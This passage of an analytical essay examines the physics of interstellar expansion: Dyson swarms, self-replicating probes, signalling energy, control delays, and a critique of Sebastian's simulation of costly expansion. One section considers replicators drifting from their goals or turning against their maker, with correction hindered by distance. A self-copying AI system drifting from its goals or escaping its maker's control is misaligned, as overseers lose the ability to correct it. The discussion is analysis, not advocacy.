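In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) describes another way to brake, which he credits to Eric Drexler. The main craft fires the payload backwards from a gun, or releases it with a sail and slows it with a laser. The payload stops while the rest flies on. This avoids the limits of the rocket equation because the energy for braking stays in the main craft, so the payload doesn't have to slow down its own fuel.

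### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Most of the swarm would be thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells.

"Eternity in Six Hours" simulates taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. It assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power lifts material into space, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so a square kilometre of collectors can lift about 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of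 that is enough to build about 670 more square kilometres. Six rounds of this growth would produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun, which is why the simulation finishes in 31 years, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four.

The exact growth rate makes little difference on astronomical timescales. If each square kilometre of the swarm produced only enough material for nine more every five years, finishing the swarm would take about 83 years. If the swarm just doubled every five years, it would take about 280 years.

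The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from local material. Faster probes can reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of reach. Probes sent to the most distant targets could do without a braking rocket, because the expansion would leave them moving slowly relative to the galaxies they reached.

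| Braking method | Launch speed | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Sun's output needed, 30-gram replicators | Sun's output needed, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
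| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launches would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in six hours, but finishing them in that time is unrealistic because it would mean launching 70,000 probes a second. Spread over 1,000 years, they would take less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The antimatter figure is optimistic because it assumes that factories can make antimatter without wasting any energy.

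The extra probes allow for collisions with dust. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can survive an impact as energetic as a grenade blast. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms would hit that hard. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is then

R = e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the furthest galaxies and a front of one square centimetre, R is about 31, which they round up to 40.

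This formula bears on restraint because the number of probes needed for each arrival rises exponentially with distance, faster than the volume within reach. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, a direct flight to the furthest galaxies would need about 10¹⁵ probes for each one that arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that even leaving our local group of galaxies would become difficult. But their formula still gives a probe to the Virgo cluster, about 54 million light years away, an 87% chance of arriving. Probes could therefore spread in shorter hops and build replacements at each stop, which would keep the number needed for each arrival small.

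The numbers behind the six-hour result vary a great deal in quality:

| Input | Value | Kind of coefficient | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy at half light speed | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J/kg | Derived | Relativity |
| Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | Measured | Astronomy |
| Exhaust speeds | 4.0% to 57% of light speed | Estimated | Known reactions, in engines nobody has built |
| Launcher efficiency | 50% | Estimated | Theoretical designs that approach 100% |
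| Replicator mass | 30 grams to 500 tonnes | Estimated | Seeds, and a 1980 engineering design |
| Dangerous dust grains | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁸ per cm³ | Estimated | An X-ray limit and a model of grain sizes |
| Time to make and place a collector | 5 years | Imposed | Chosen as a cautious figure |
| Share of power that lifts material | 10% | Imposed | Chosen as a cautious figure |

Full automation does not appear in the table because it is not a number, but the whole plan depends on it.

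### What a new star repays

We can judge whether a launch is worthwhile by comparing the energy it takes with the energy available from the star it reaches. A 500-tonne replicator without braking fuel, travelling at half the speed of light, has a kinetic energy of 7 × 10²¹ joules, which the Sun gives out in about 20 microseconds. Braking fuel and energy losses raise the requirement considerably. With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies for the swarm and the launcher, each replicator takes about 0.07 seconds of the Sun's output if it brakes using fusion, or about two minutes if it uses fission.

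Even if sending one probe took two minutes of the Sun's output, a swarm around a second star like the Sun would collect 250,000 times that energy in its first year, and such a star shines for billions of years. Most stars are much dimmer, but a swarm around one with a hundredth of the Sun's output would still need less than four hours to collect the energy for one probe. If only one probe in a million succeeded, each success would take about four years of the Sun's output.

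In the earlier algebra, v is far larger than c, and c does not rise with distance, so delay is a more serious deterrent than the energy needed. Suppose the star is 100 light years away, the probe travels at half the speed of light with fission braking, and the replicator needs 50 years to build a swarm. An agent benefits from the trip if it discounts future energy by less than about 6% a year. For a star 10,000 light years away, the rate has to be below about 0.1%. An impatient agent might therefore stop after the nearest stars even though the energy needed to go further would be trivial.

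### Doubts about the machines

The energy calculation depends on the assumption that replicators work. Armstrong said in 2018 that the main assumption is completing the loop in which collectors power the mining that makes more collectors. Nobody has built a machine that can make a full copy of itself, including its computer chips, from raw rock. He also said that many people find the 30-gram replicator ridiculous, though he was not sure whether they thought it too heavy or too light.

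Living things show that matter can copy itself, but an acorn relies on soil, air and water that an asteroid doesn't have. The 500-tonne figure, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, is a safer estimate. It might still be too low, since a modern chip factory alone weighs far more. But launching a million-tonne replicator at half the speed of light, with fission braking, would take only about three days of the Sun's output. Slow copying wouldn't prevent expansion either. Freitas's machine would have taken 500 years to make one copy, but at that rate 500 tonnes of machinery would grow to half the mass of Mercury in about 29,000 years.

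Developing the first replicator could take enormous effort, but an agent has to do it only once. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that this initial effort is spread over later generations, which require nothing more from the civilisation that started the process. It also estimates that the choice of propulsion changes the time needed to settle the galaxy by only about a factor of 100.

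Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, but dismantling the planet on the 31-year schedule would itself produce far more heat. If lifting the material takes a tenth of the energy, the other nine-tenths is at least 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. Releasing all of it at Mercury during the last four years would heat the planet's surface to about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Keeping the planet at 1,000 K would extend the work to about 120,000 years. Builders could avoid most of this delay by processing the material in orbit, where they have room for radiators. Even the slow schedule is shorter than the 200,000 years a probe would need to cross the galaxy at half the speed of light.

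Launchers would also have to be far faster than today's electromagnetic guns, which fire projectiles at a few kilometres per second. SpaceX says it intends to build an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon to launch cargo without rockets. Reaching half the speed of light at 1,000 times the Earth's gravity would take a track 1.4 × 10¹² metres long, more than nine times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An agent could use one track to launch a very large number of probes, and the track could be shorter if the probes tolerated greater acceleration.

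Armstrong and Sandberg call the dust estimate and the efficiency of the rockets the most vulnerable parts of their design. The fuels raise further problems:

- Uranium-235, the fission fuel, has a half-life of about 700 million years. On a flight of a billion light years at half the speed of light, more than 80% of it would decay before the probe arrived. The probe could carry longer-lived thorium or uranium-238 and convert it into fission fuel near the end.
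- Their fusion fuel contains tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. Helium-3 could replace it, since it is stable and releases about as much energy per kilogram when it fuses with deuterium.
- A 500-tonne replicator braking from half the speed of light would need about 500 million tonnes of fission fuel. At the uranium content they assume for Mercury, the planet has enough uranium-235 for only about 40 such probes.

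The shortage of uranium restricts heavy, fast probes, but not slower ones or those powered by fusion. Radioactive decay matters on journeys between galaxies, but hardly at all on journeys between neighbouring stars.

At half the speed of light, a probe to a star 100 light years away must also keep working for 200 years, about four times as long as Voyager 1 has been flying. At that speed, each hydrogen atom in its path would hit with about the energy of a proton in a cancer-therapy beam, but 15 centimetres of water would stop it. A flight to a distant galaxy would take billions of years, and there is no evidence that any complex machine, even a self-repairing one, could last that long. Armstrong and Sandberg's conclusion is therefore much better supported for the Milky Way than for the reachable universe.

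### Using matter where it is, or hauling it home

After landing, probably on an asteroid near a star, a replicator would build collectors and factories, then a swarm, and then launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg propose that it send probes to nearly every star in the galaxy at once, so that two or three generations of replicators could reach almost all of them. With fusion braking, sending a 500-tonne replicator to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars at a tenth of the speed of light would use about 34 days of the Sun's energy output.

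All of this assumes that the agent values what its replicators do far away. If it wants to bring the matter home, it has to move far more than 500 tonnes. Bringing back an Earth-mass planet at 1% of the speed of light would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 2,200 years. At half the speed of light, it would take as much as the Sun emits in about 7 million years.

Whether moving matter is worthwhile depends on its speed and how the agent uses it. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy, or 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. Accelerating the hydrogen to 12% of the speed of light takes the same amount of energy, so delivering it any faster would use more energy than it could provide. Accelerating it to 1% of the speed of light takes less than a hundredth of the energy it would yield. Matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release up to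 42% of its mass as energy, which raises the break-even speed to 71% of the speed of light. These figures exclude losses and braking, although a launcher running in reverse at home could catch the cargo and recover part of its energy.

Moving a kilogram of matter through space at a given speed takes the same energy however far it travels. This energy requirement can make fast delivery pointless, but it gives a patient agent no reason to stop at any particular distance.

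An agent could also convert the matter into energy where it is and send the energy home as a beam of light. This avoids the energy needed to accelerate the matter, but the expansion of the universe stretches the light and weakens the beam. Because of the expansion, a replicator travelling at nearly the speed of light could send energy back from at most half the greatest distance it could reach, measured on a map that expands with the universe. A sphere of half the radius has one-eighth of the volume, so an agent that only wants energy to use at home would gain nothing from at least seven-eighths of the galaxies its replicators could settle.

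## Calculations of the cost of signalling and control over distance

An agent whose machines have spread to other stars may want to hear from them and direct what they do. But replies take time to arrive, every bit sent takes energy, and machines far apart may stop working towards the same goals. Arguments about expansion often conflate these three difficulties.

### How far control can reach

On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, about 173 AU. Four days earlier, NASA had noticed that it had stopped sending data. A command takes a day to arrive and the response another day, so finding the cause could take weeks or longer, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. Meanwhile, one of the spacecraft's onboard computers kept its antenna pointed at Earth.

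The same arithmetic gives a general limit. Suppose something changes at a distance L from a controller. The news takes a time L/c to arrive, where c is the speed of light, and the controller's instructions take another L/c to get back. If conditions change again after a time τ, the instructions are still useful only if 2L/c is no more than τ, so the greatest distance for control is

L = cτ/2.

Sebastian uses this formula to argue that a civilisation cannot hold together over interstellar distances. The table extends his two main examples, one day and one week:

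| Time before conditions change | Greatest distance for control | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 150,000 km | Less than halfway to the Moon |
| 1 day | 87 AU | Almost three times as far as Neptune |
| 1 week | 606 AU | 3.5 times as far as Voyager 1 |
| 2 years | 1 light-year | A quarter of the way to Proxima Centauri |
| 8.5 years | 4.2 light-years | Proxima Centauri |
| 52,000 years | 26,000 light-years | The centre of the Milky Way |

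Sebastian writes in one passage that control cannot reach Proxima for any response time under about two years. That is true, but the threshold is about 8.5 years, close to the 8.4 he gives in a caption.

The maximum distance over which control is possible grows in proportion to τ. Unlike the speed of light, τ is chosen by the modeller rather than measured. Control doesn't reach the Moon if τ is one second, but it reaches further than the width of the Milky Way if τ is 10¹³ seconds (about 320,000 years). This conflicts with Sebastian's conclusion, drawn from varying τ over thirteen orders of magnitude, that the choice doesn't matter.

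The right value depends on the task. An agent under attack might need to respond within a day. Carefully arranged collectors around a star like the Sun would take about 150,000 years to drift noticeably, by Lacki's estimate, so a controller 75,000 light-years away could correct them in time. Breakdowns inside the swarm need much faster attention, but a computer next to the swarm can handle them, just as Voyager's computer points its antenna.

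### Delays inside a very large computer

Delay is a more serious problem for a machine whose parts have to work together closely. Sandberg measures it with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step),

which is the number of steps a part of the machine can complete while a signal crosses the whole. A human brain is about 10 centimetres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and its cells take about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. For the microprocessors of 1999, it was a hundredth or less.

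Sandberg then sketches three enormous computers:

| Computer | Size | Time per step | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zeus", a sphere of diamond-like material | 9,000 km in radius | 10⁻¹² s | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| "Uranos", a Dyson swarm | 1 AU in radius | 10⁻¹² s | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| "Chronos", a ball of matter denser than an atomic nucleus | About 100 km | About 10⁻²⁴ s | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Chronos is by far the smallest of these machines but has the worst delays, because its parts are so fast. Speeding up the parts of a computer has the same effect on S as moving them further apart.

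Connections also take up room. If every processor in a sphere has the same number of long-distance links, the number of links grows with the cube of the radius and their average length grows with the radius. Their total volume therefore grows with the fourth power of the radius, faster than the volume of the sphere, which grows with the cube. In Zeus, the links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick around an interior filled with links.

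Sending a bit through a channel with thermal noise at temperature T also takes at least about kT of energy, although a well-designed machine could recover much of it afterwards. Zeus has 2.5 × 10³⁹ links and, at 4 K, can shed only about 10¹⁰ watts of heat. If it recovered none of the signalling energy, each link could carry one bit every 160 days.

A single, closely connected machine has requirements that grow faster than its size. Sandberg suggests that a mind could avoid this with a hierarchy. In a human brain, fast local systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems that span the whole brain step in when needed. A mind that acted as a whole at human speed, over about a tenth of a second, could be 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down. With more levels it could be much larger, though its highest level would have to think more slowly. The proposal is a conjecture,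 and the brain is the main evidence for it.

### Do fast minds find the stars too far away?

Jacob Cannell argued in 2011 that fast minds would have little interest in space. An artificial brain built from electronic circuits might think a million times faster than a person and experience a year about every 30 seconds. To such a mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about the speed of a jet airliner. Sending a question to Proxima Centauri and receiving an answer would take 8.5 million subjective years. At a billion times human speed, light would cover only 30 centimetres in a subjective second, so the core of a mind would have to fit in a space about the size of a desktop computer.

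Cannell drew two conclusions. First, a civilisation of fast minds would break up into separate cultures, because new ideas would appear much faster than they could spread. If minds ran a million times faster, messages around the Earth would seem about as slow as they were before the telegraph. Second, such a civilisation would grow inwards, because it could put the resources for a starship into denser and faster computers instead, and each increase in speed would make the journey seem longer.

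The second conclusion assumes that a mind becomes less patient as it thinks faster. Several readers disputed this when the essay appeared. One suggested that an agent's discount rate should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict, not on how fast it thinks. Others pointed out that a fast mind could slow down or switch itself off while it waited, and that a single group with different tastes could settle the stars while everybody else stayed at home. Growth inwards is also limited, because a given amount of matter can hold only so much information.

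Cannell's reasoning would also rule out switching to the better computers. He noted that at a billion times human speed, replacing the hardware in eight hours would take almost a million subjective years. An agent that discounted the future by 1% per subjective year would see no point in starting the replacement.

One reader gave trading computers as a real example of the first conclusion. They act so quickly that news from more than a few kilometres away can arrive too late to be useful. Firms still trade in distant markets by putting a computer next to each exchange and letting it trade by itself.

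### The energy needed to send a bit

Light spreads out as it travels, however carefully the transmitter focuses it. A beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D spreads by an angle of roughly λ/D, so after a distance d it is about λd/D wide. If the transmitting mirror has area A₁ = D², the beam now covers an area of λ²d²/A₁, and a receiving mirror of area A₂ catches a fraction A₁A₂/(λ²d²) of it. Each photon, or particle of light, carries an energy of hc/λ. If the receiver needs one photon per bit, the transmitter has to send out

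E = hcλd²/(A₁A₂)

for every bit that arrives.

If a mirror of one square kilometre sends light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre to an identical mirror 4 light-years away, the beam arrives about 38,000 kilometres wide, three times the width of the Earth. The second mirror receives one photon in 1.4 billion. At one received photon per bit, sending each bit takes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, which is about the energy a B200 chip uses for 1,300 eight-bit operations.

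The energy needed to send each bit grows with the square of the distance. This follows directly from the physics of light, so it doesn't require extrapolating from beads in water to civilisations. In the earlier algebra, a quadratic term always leads to a stopping point, but the position of that point depends on the coefficient, which is very small here. Sending a bit from 50,000 light-years away would take about 0.04 joules. At that distance, a one-gigawatt transmitter could send home 22 billion bits per second, while lighting its mirror about as strongly as sunlight does. One gigawatt is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the Sun's output.

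The result depends heavily on the size of the mirrors, and nobody has built an optical mirror of a square kilometre. The example also ignores dust and background light. *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (The Watchers, 2026) reports that Voyager 1 transmits at about 23 watts and 160 bits per second, which is 0.14 joules per bit. With the same energy, the square-kilometre mirrors could send a bit about 90,000 light-years.

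Small mirrors capture far less of the transmitted light. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (Gertz and Marcy, 2022) considers mirrors about a metre across, one near the Sun and one at Alpha Centauri. The receiver would catch one of every 2 × 10²⁰ photons sent. A probe that turned the energy of 100 kilograms of uranium into light would deliver only about 2 × 10¹³ bits, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

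An agent can avoid the quadratic growth in energy per bit in two ways. It can build larger mirrors, since the energy per bit stays the same if both mirrors double in area each time the distance doubles. It can also use relays. If a signal travels in ten equal hops, each hop takes a hundredth of the energy of a direct beam, so the whole chain takes a tenth. Gertz and Marcy propose placing relays every hundredth of a light-year, about 420 between the Sun and Alpha Centauri, though each would need its own power supply and steering.

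An agent that had settled the stars along the way could put its relays there. With a square-kilometre mirror every 4 light-years, the energy per bit rises only in proportion to distance:

| Distance | Direct beam | Relays every 4 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 light-years | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ J | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ J |
| 100 light-years | 2 × 10⁻⁷ J | 7 × 10⁻⁹ J |
| 10,000 light-years | 2 × 10⁻³ J | 7 × 10⁻⁷ J |
| 50,000 light-years | 4 × 10⁻² J | 4 × 10⁻⁶ J |

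### Sending data as cargo

An agent could also write its data onto a solid object and ship it. The object doesn't spread out on the way, so the energy needed depends on its speed and on how many bits each kilogram holds, but not on the distance.

In 2004 the engineer Christopher Rose and the physicist Gregory Wright argued for shipping messages as physical packages. Their main example is a message sent 10,000 light-years at a thousandth of the speed of light, which would take ten million years to arrive. Rose, in *Cosmic Communications*, compares this with radio signals between two dishes like the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which was 305 metres across. Shipping takes about 10⁸ times less energy, even after allowing for requirements such as shielding and slowing down on arrival. Radio takes less energy for messages shorter than about 10¹⁴ bits, because even a short message needs a shield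 if it is shipped.

The result depends heavily on how densely the data is packed. Voyager carries about 10⁹ bits in 900 kilograms, and *ET Might Write, Not Radiate* (Rose, 2006) puts the energy needed at about 800 joules per bit, even for an efficient launch. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) describes a tape made of long carbon molecules, with different atoms attached to mark the data and an estimated capacity of 10²³ bits per gram, including packaging. At a tenth of the speed of light, launching and stopping it would take about 10⁻¹¹ joules per bit, some thirty times less than the square-kilometre mirrors need over 4 light-years. Nobody has made such a tape. DNA holds about 200 times less per gram, and at that density shipping would use less energy than the mirrors only beyond about 10 light-years.

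Light could again use less energy than cargo if the receiver used a star's gravity as a lens. Hippke and colleagues calculate that, with metre-sized telescopes, this would be true out to a few thousand light-years for cargo travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Gertz and Marcy doubt that it would work in practice, because the planets' gravity moves the Sun by about a million kilometres over several years and the telescope would have to follow that movement.

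Astronomy reported that the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan questioned whether energy per bit is the right basis for choosing between beams and cargo. Speed matters more for an agent that has to give orders, and cargo travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes ten times as long as a beam. Cargo is better suited to moving large amounts of information. A replicator is itself cargo and could carry 10²⁶ bits from home on one kilogram of the carbon tape, so it would seldom need to request more.

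### Copies that act on their own

An agent can expand without central control if its replicators carry everything they need. Sebastian acknowledges this objection to his delay limit, but replies that a civilisation which leaves distant decisions to independent agents has fragmented rather than expanded as a single system. He says that whether this counts as expansion is a matter of definition. He also expects each fragment to reach the same limits and settle down in the same way.

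The definition matters less than what the original agent wants. Distant fragments are of little use to an agent that wants to think as one mind with all the matter it controls. But if it wants as many paperclips as possible, a factory 1,000 light-years away serves its goal even if the two never exchange a message. Local control also does not always mean fragmentation. Sebastian describes the octopus, which has about two-thirds of its nerve cells in its arms, as something like a federation of partly independent agents, yet it is still one animal.

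Gathering resources also takes far less communication than thinking does. Sandberg notes that communication in a large system can range from almost none, in a passive store of information, to an amount that grows with the sixth power of the system's radius. The sixth power applies when every part exchanges messages with every other part, because the number of parts grows with the cube of the radius and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. Such a machine would soon reach a size at which adding more parts was not worthwhile. Replicators that each build a swarm around a different star need very little communication. The agent can assign the stars before launch, so the number of messages each replicator needs does not grow with the number of replicators.

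Replicators do need to keep the same goals, and preserving a written description of those goals is the easy part. If the description is a billion bits long and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, a single copy would contain about one error on average. If the replicator carries three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, the chance of any error falls to about three in a billion, provided that the errors are independent.

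But a machine that learns and redesigns itself could come to interpret its goals differently, even with a perfect copy of the original text. Suppose each replicator has a fixed chance per year of permanently changing its goals. If that chance is one in a million, about 82% would keep their goals for the 200,000 years it takes to cross the galaxy at half the speed of light. If it is one in 10,000, almost none would. Nobody has measured this rate for any machine, so any figure is an assumption.

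Distance makes drift harder to correct, though it doesn't cause it, since the agent at home could change in the same way while it waited. If a replicator 100 light-years away turned against its maker, the news would take 100 years to arrive, and a probe sent in response at half the speed of light would take another 200. In those 300 years, the replicator could finish a Dyson swarm even if its collectors doubled only every five years. An agent that didn't trust its copies might therefore choose not to send any, however little energy they needed.

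## Simulations and scaling models in which expansion is made costly

None of the energy requirements calculated so far would stop a patient agent that trusts its copies, but in two models of whole civilisations, those that keep growing burn out. Sebastian simulates civilisations that lose resources faster as their reach grows, and Wong and Bartlett extend a growth law for cities to a connected planet.

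### The case for a penalty

Most arguments for restraint fail if even one civilisation ignores them. If 99 civilisations in 100 prefer to stay at home, the remaining one could still keep sending out copies until they fill the galaxy.

Sebastian answers that the exception would die out, because if spreading uses up more resources than it brings in, a civilisation grows weaker the further it expands, whatever it wants. Over astronomical times, even small losses would be enough. A lineage (a civilisation and its descendants) whose resources shrank by 1% every million years would have about 1/23,000 of them left after a billion years.

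Some burdens of size grow steeply, such as the links and messages inside Sandberg's closely connected machines. Sebastian adds evidence from brains, citing the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so large brains save no energy per neuron. In larger brains, a smaller fraction of the neurons in the cortex have long-distance connections. Sebastian concludes that intelligence improves by organising a limited amount of tissue better, not by spreading.

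The evidence from brains is weaker than it looks. If a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, then each neuron uses a constant amount, which in the earlier algebra never produces a stopping point by itself. Sebastian also cites the argument that cooking allowed human brains to grow by supplying more calories. If that is right, getting more energy made more intelligence possible.

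### Sebastian's model

Sebastian represents each civilisation by one equation for its resources:

Ṙ = gR(1 − R/K) − αeRL²/τ − ξ(t)R(1 − γc).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R, Ṙ | The civilisation's resources, and the rate at which they change |
| g | Growth rate while resources are far below capacity |
| K | Capacity, the most resources the civilisation can sustain |
| α | Strength of the penalty on expansion |
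| e | Share of its surplus that the civilisation invests in reach, from 0 to 1 |
| L | Accumulated reach, which grows with eR |
| τ | Time taken by an operation |
| ξ(t) | Random shocks from the environment |
| c | Coupling, the share invested in local integration, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | How strongly coupling protects against shocks |

Without the last two terms, resources would grow almost exponentially at first and level off at K. The middle term removes resources as reach grows, and the last removes them at random. A civilisation dies when R falls below a set threshold.

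Sebastian ran 20 random trials for each pairing of 25 values of e with 25 values of c, or 12,500 runs in all. The civilisations he calls grabby (e above 0.5 and c below 0.3) lasted 204 million years on average, while those he calls homeostatic (e below 0.3 and c above 0.5) lasted 923 million years, about 4.5 times as long. He reports no test of statistical significance because the penalty is built into the model, and with so many runs any difference would look significant.

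There are other reasons to treat the figure of 4.5 with caution. The homeostatic average was close to the maximum the simulation allowed, so it depends partly on when Sebastian stopped the runs. The two groups also differ in both e and c, so the ratio combines the effects of expanding less and being better protected from shocks. Comparing civilisations with the same c would separate these effects. Finally, e and c add up to more than 1 in nearly half of the grid, which is impossible if both are shares of the same surplus.

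### Can a lineage escape by splitting?

A civilisation might avoid the penalty by breaking into independent pieces, each with a small reach. Sebastian tested this by letting a civilisation split whenever L passed a threshold. The parent kept half its resources, and its reach fell to half the threshold. The daughter got the other half of the resources, began with no reach, and inherited slightly altered values of e and c.

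He ran the model for 1.5 billion simulated years, both without splitting and with splitting thresholds of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40 in the model's own units of reach. One set of runs began with 200 civilisations spread evenly over all values of e and c. With splitting, the survivors had an average e of only 0.12 to 0.15, and at most four of about 8,000 were grabby.

Another set of simulations began with 200 grabby civilisations. Without splitting, they died out within about 550 million years. With splitting, their numbers rose to 10,000, but they still died out after 1.2 to 1.4 billion years. Sebastian concludes that splitting delays burnout without preventing it, because daughter civilisations resemble their parents and face the same penalty.

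### What the equation assumes

Expansion brings no benefit in this model, because neither the growth rate g nor the capacity K rises with L. A civilisation that reaches a thousand stars can sustain no more than one that stays at home, and any e above zero can only lower R. This follows from the equation without running the model, however small α is.

The penalty also multiplies R. Doubling a civilisation's resources doubles its losses, even if its reach stays the same. Leaving out shocks and dividing by R gives the fractional rate of change:

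Ṙ/R = g(1 − R/K) − αeL²/τ.

The growth part can never exceed g, so resources must shrink once αeL²/τ is larger than g. That happens beyond a reach of

L* = √(gτ/αe).

K does not appear in this formula, so a civilisation with a billion times the capacity would begin to decline at the same distance. But L* depends heavily on α. If α were ten billion times smaller, L* would be 100,000 times larger, which is the ratio of the Milky Way's width to one light-year.

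A fast-growing agent could withstand a large penalty. If its collectors doubled every five years, g would be about 14% a year, and the agent would shrink only if expansion used up more than 14% of everything it held each year.

Civilisations in the model cannot stop expanding, because each keeps the same e for life and its reach never shrinks. But the penalty contains e, so a civilisation that set e to zero would keep its territory and incur no further penalty. Under the model's equation, an agent could expand almost to L*, stop, and last as long as one with the same coupling that had never expanded.

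Because e is constant, the homeostatic civilisations would burn out too unless their e were exactly zero. If reach grows at a rate proportional to eR, and resources grow quickly compared with reach, the time to burnout is proportional to e to the power −1.5. A civilisation with an e of 0.15 therefore takes about 11 times as long to burn out as one with an e of 0.75.

The shock term leaves out another benefit of reach. In the equation, coupling protects a civilisation without any penalty, but spreading out gives no protection. Real disasters are often local. If each of ten settlements had an independent one-in-ten chance of destruction in some period, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion.

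The formula for L* also gives reason to doubt that a lineage would die out at every splitting threshold, as it did at three thresholds in the splitting experiments. Per unit of resources, a civilisation that splits at a reach of 0.15 faces at most about a seventh of the penalty faced by one that splits at 0.40. With a low enough splitting threshold, the penalty would always stay below g. Splitting divides resources without destroying them, so the total should then grow, unless shocks outpaced growth or repeated halving pushed the pieces below the survival threshold.

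If daughters inherited some of their parents' infrastructure, their α would be lower and the penalty might no longer stop them. Sebastian leaves this possibility open and calls it the strongest remaining version of the objection.

The values of α and γ would show how far a civilisation could get, but the text of version 13 doesn't give them, or the values of g and K. Sebastian names a public script, filter_simulation.py, but it isn't among the files listed for *Genesis*, his public collection of simulations under the username Kquant03. Third Space, a later page about his projects, mentions a simulation called The Filter as part of that collection but gives no coefficients. The page also lists a version 15 of the paper.

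### From a bead in water to a civilisation

Sebastian takes the term L²/τ from a formula that Boyd and colleagues derived for a memory device. In that formula, L is the spread of a particle's position, and the factor in front of L²/τ comes from friction. Sebastian instead uses L for the distance a civilisation has reached, mostly through a near-vacuum.

The term also changes meaning, from the energy for one operation in Boyd and colleagues' calculation to a continuing loss, multiplied by everything the civilisation owns, in Sebastian's penalty. A friction coefficient is measured in kilograms per second, while α has units of inverse area, or no units if L is a fraction of some standard distance. Even a perfectly measured friction coefficient would therefore not give α without a rule for converting one into the other.

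Elsewhere in the paper, Sebastian plots the original formula, γL²/τ, where γ now stands for friction, not protection against shocks. He finds that coordinating a region 100 AU wide over 10,000 years takes a negligible share of a star's output, while coordinating a whole galaxy over 100 million years takes the output of many stars.

The galactic result requires a friction coefficient γ of about 4 × 10¹⁵ kilograms per second. Crossing 100,000 light-years in 100 million years means a speed v of about 300 kilometres per second, and at that speed the average power, γL²/τ² or γv², equals the Sun's output only if γ is that large. With the bead's friction coefficient in water, 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms per second, coordinating the galaxy would take about 1,700 watts, roughly as much as an electric kettle.

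Neither number describes a civilisation, but interstellar gas does cause some friction. At 300 kilometres per second, in gas with one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a craft with a frontal area of one square metre would have a friction coefficient of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms per second. For a total coefficient of 4 × 10¹⁵ kilograms per second, the moving craft would need a combined frontal area more than 100 million times the cross-section of a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Most coordination consists of sending messages, which can travel as light and so need no force to keep them moving.

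Direct beams offer a better physical basis for a penalty that rises with L² for every unit of resources. If every settled star must send data to the centre using mirrors of a fixed size, the energy per bit rises with the square of the distance. But the coefficient is tiny. If a star like the Sun sent home a trillion bits per second between mirrors of one square kilometre, the beam would need the star's whole output only at about 5 trillion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. That distance is some 50 times the width of the observable universe.

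### When resources grow with reach

The model's conclusion reverses if resources grow with the reachable volume and the L² penalty applies to the civilisation as a whole. The table compares this case with one in which the penalty applies to each unit of resources. Resources equal L³ in both cases, and I chose the coefficients only to make the difference easy to see.

| Reach L | Resources | Penalty on the whole (10L²) | Net gain | Penalty on every unit (L²/10,000 each) | Net gain |
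|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0.0001 | About 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 990 |
| 100 | 1 million | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1 million | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 10 million | 990 million | 100 billion | −99 billion |

If the penalty applies to every unit, total losses grow with the fifth power of reach and eventually exceed any gain. The civilisation loses only at first if the penalty applies to it as a whole, and then gains more as its reach grows.

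The same change works in Sebastian's equation. Let capacity be kL³, where k is the amount of usable resources per unit of volume, and remove R from the penalty. Without shocks, the equation becomes

Ṙ = gR(1 − R/kL³) − αeL²/τ,

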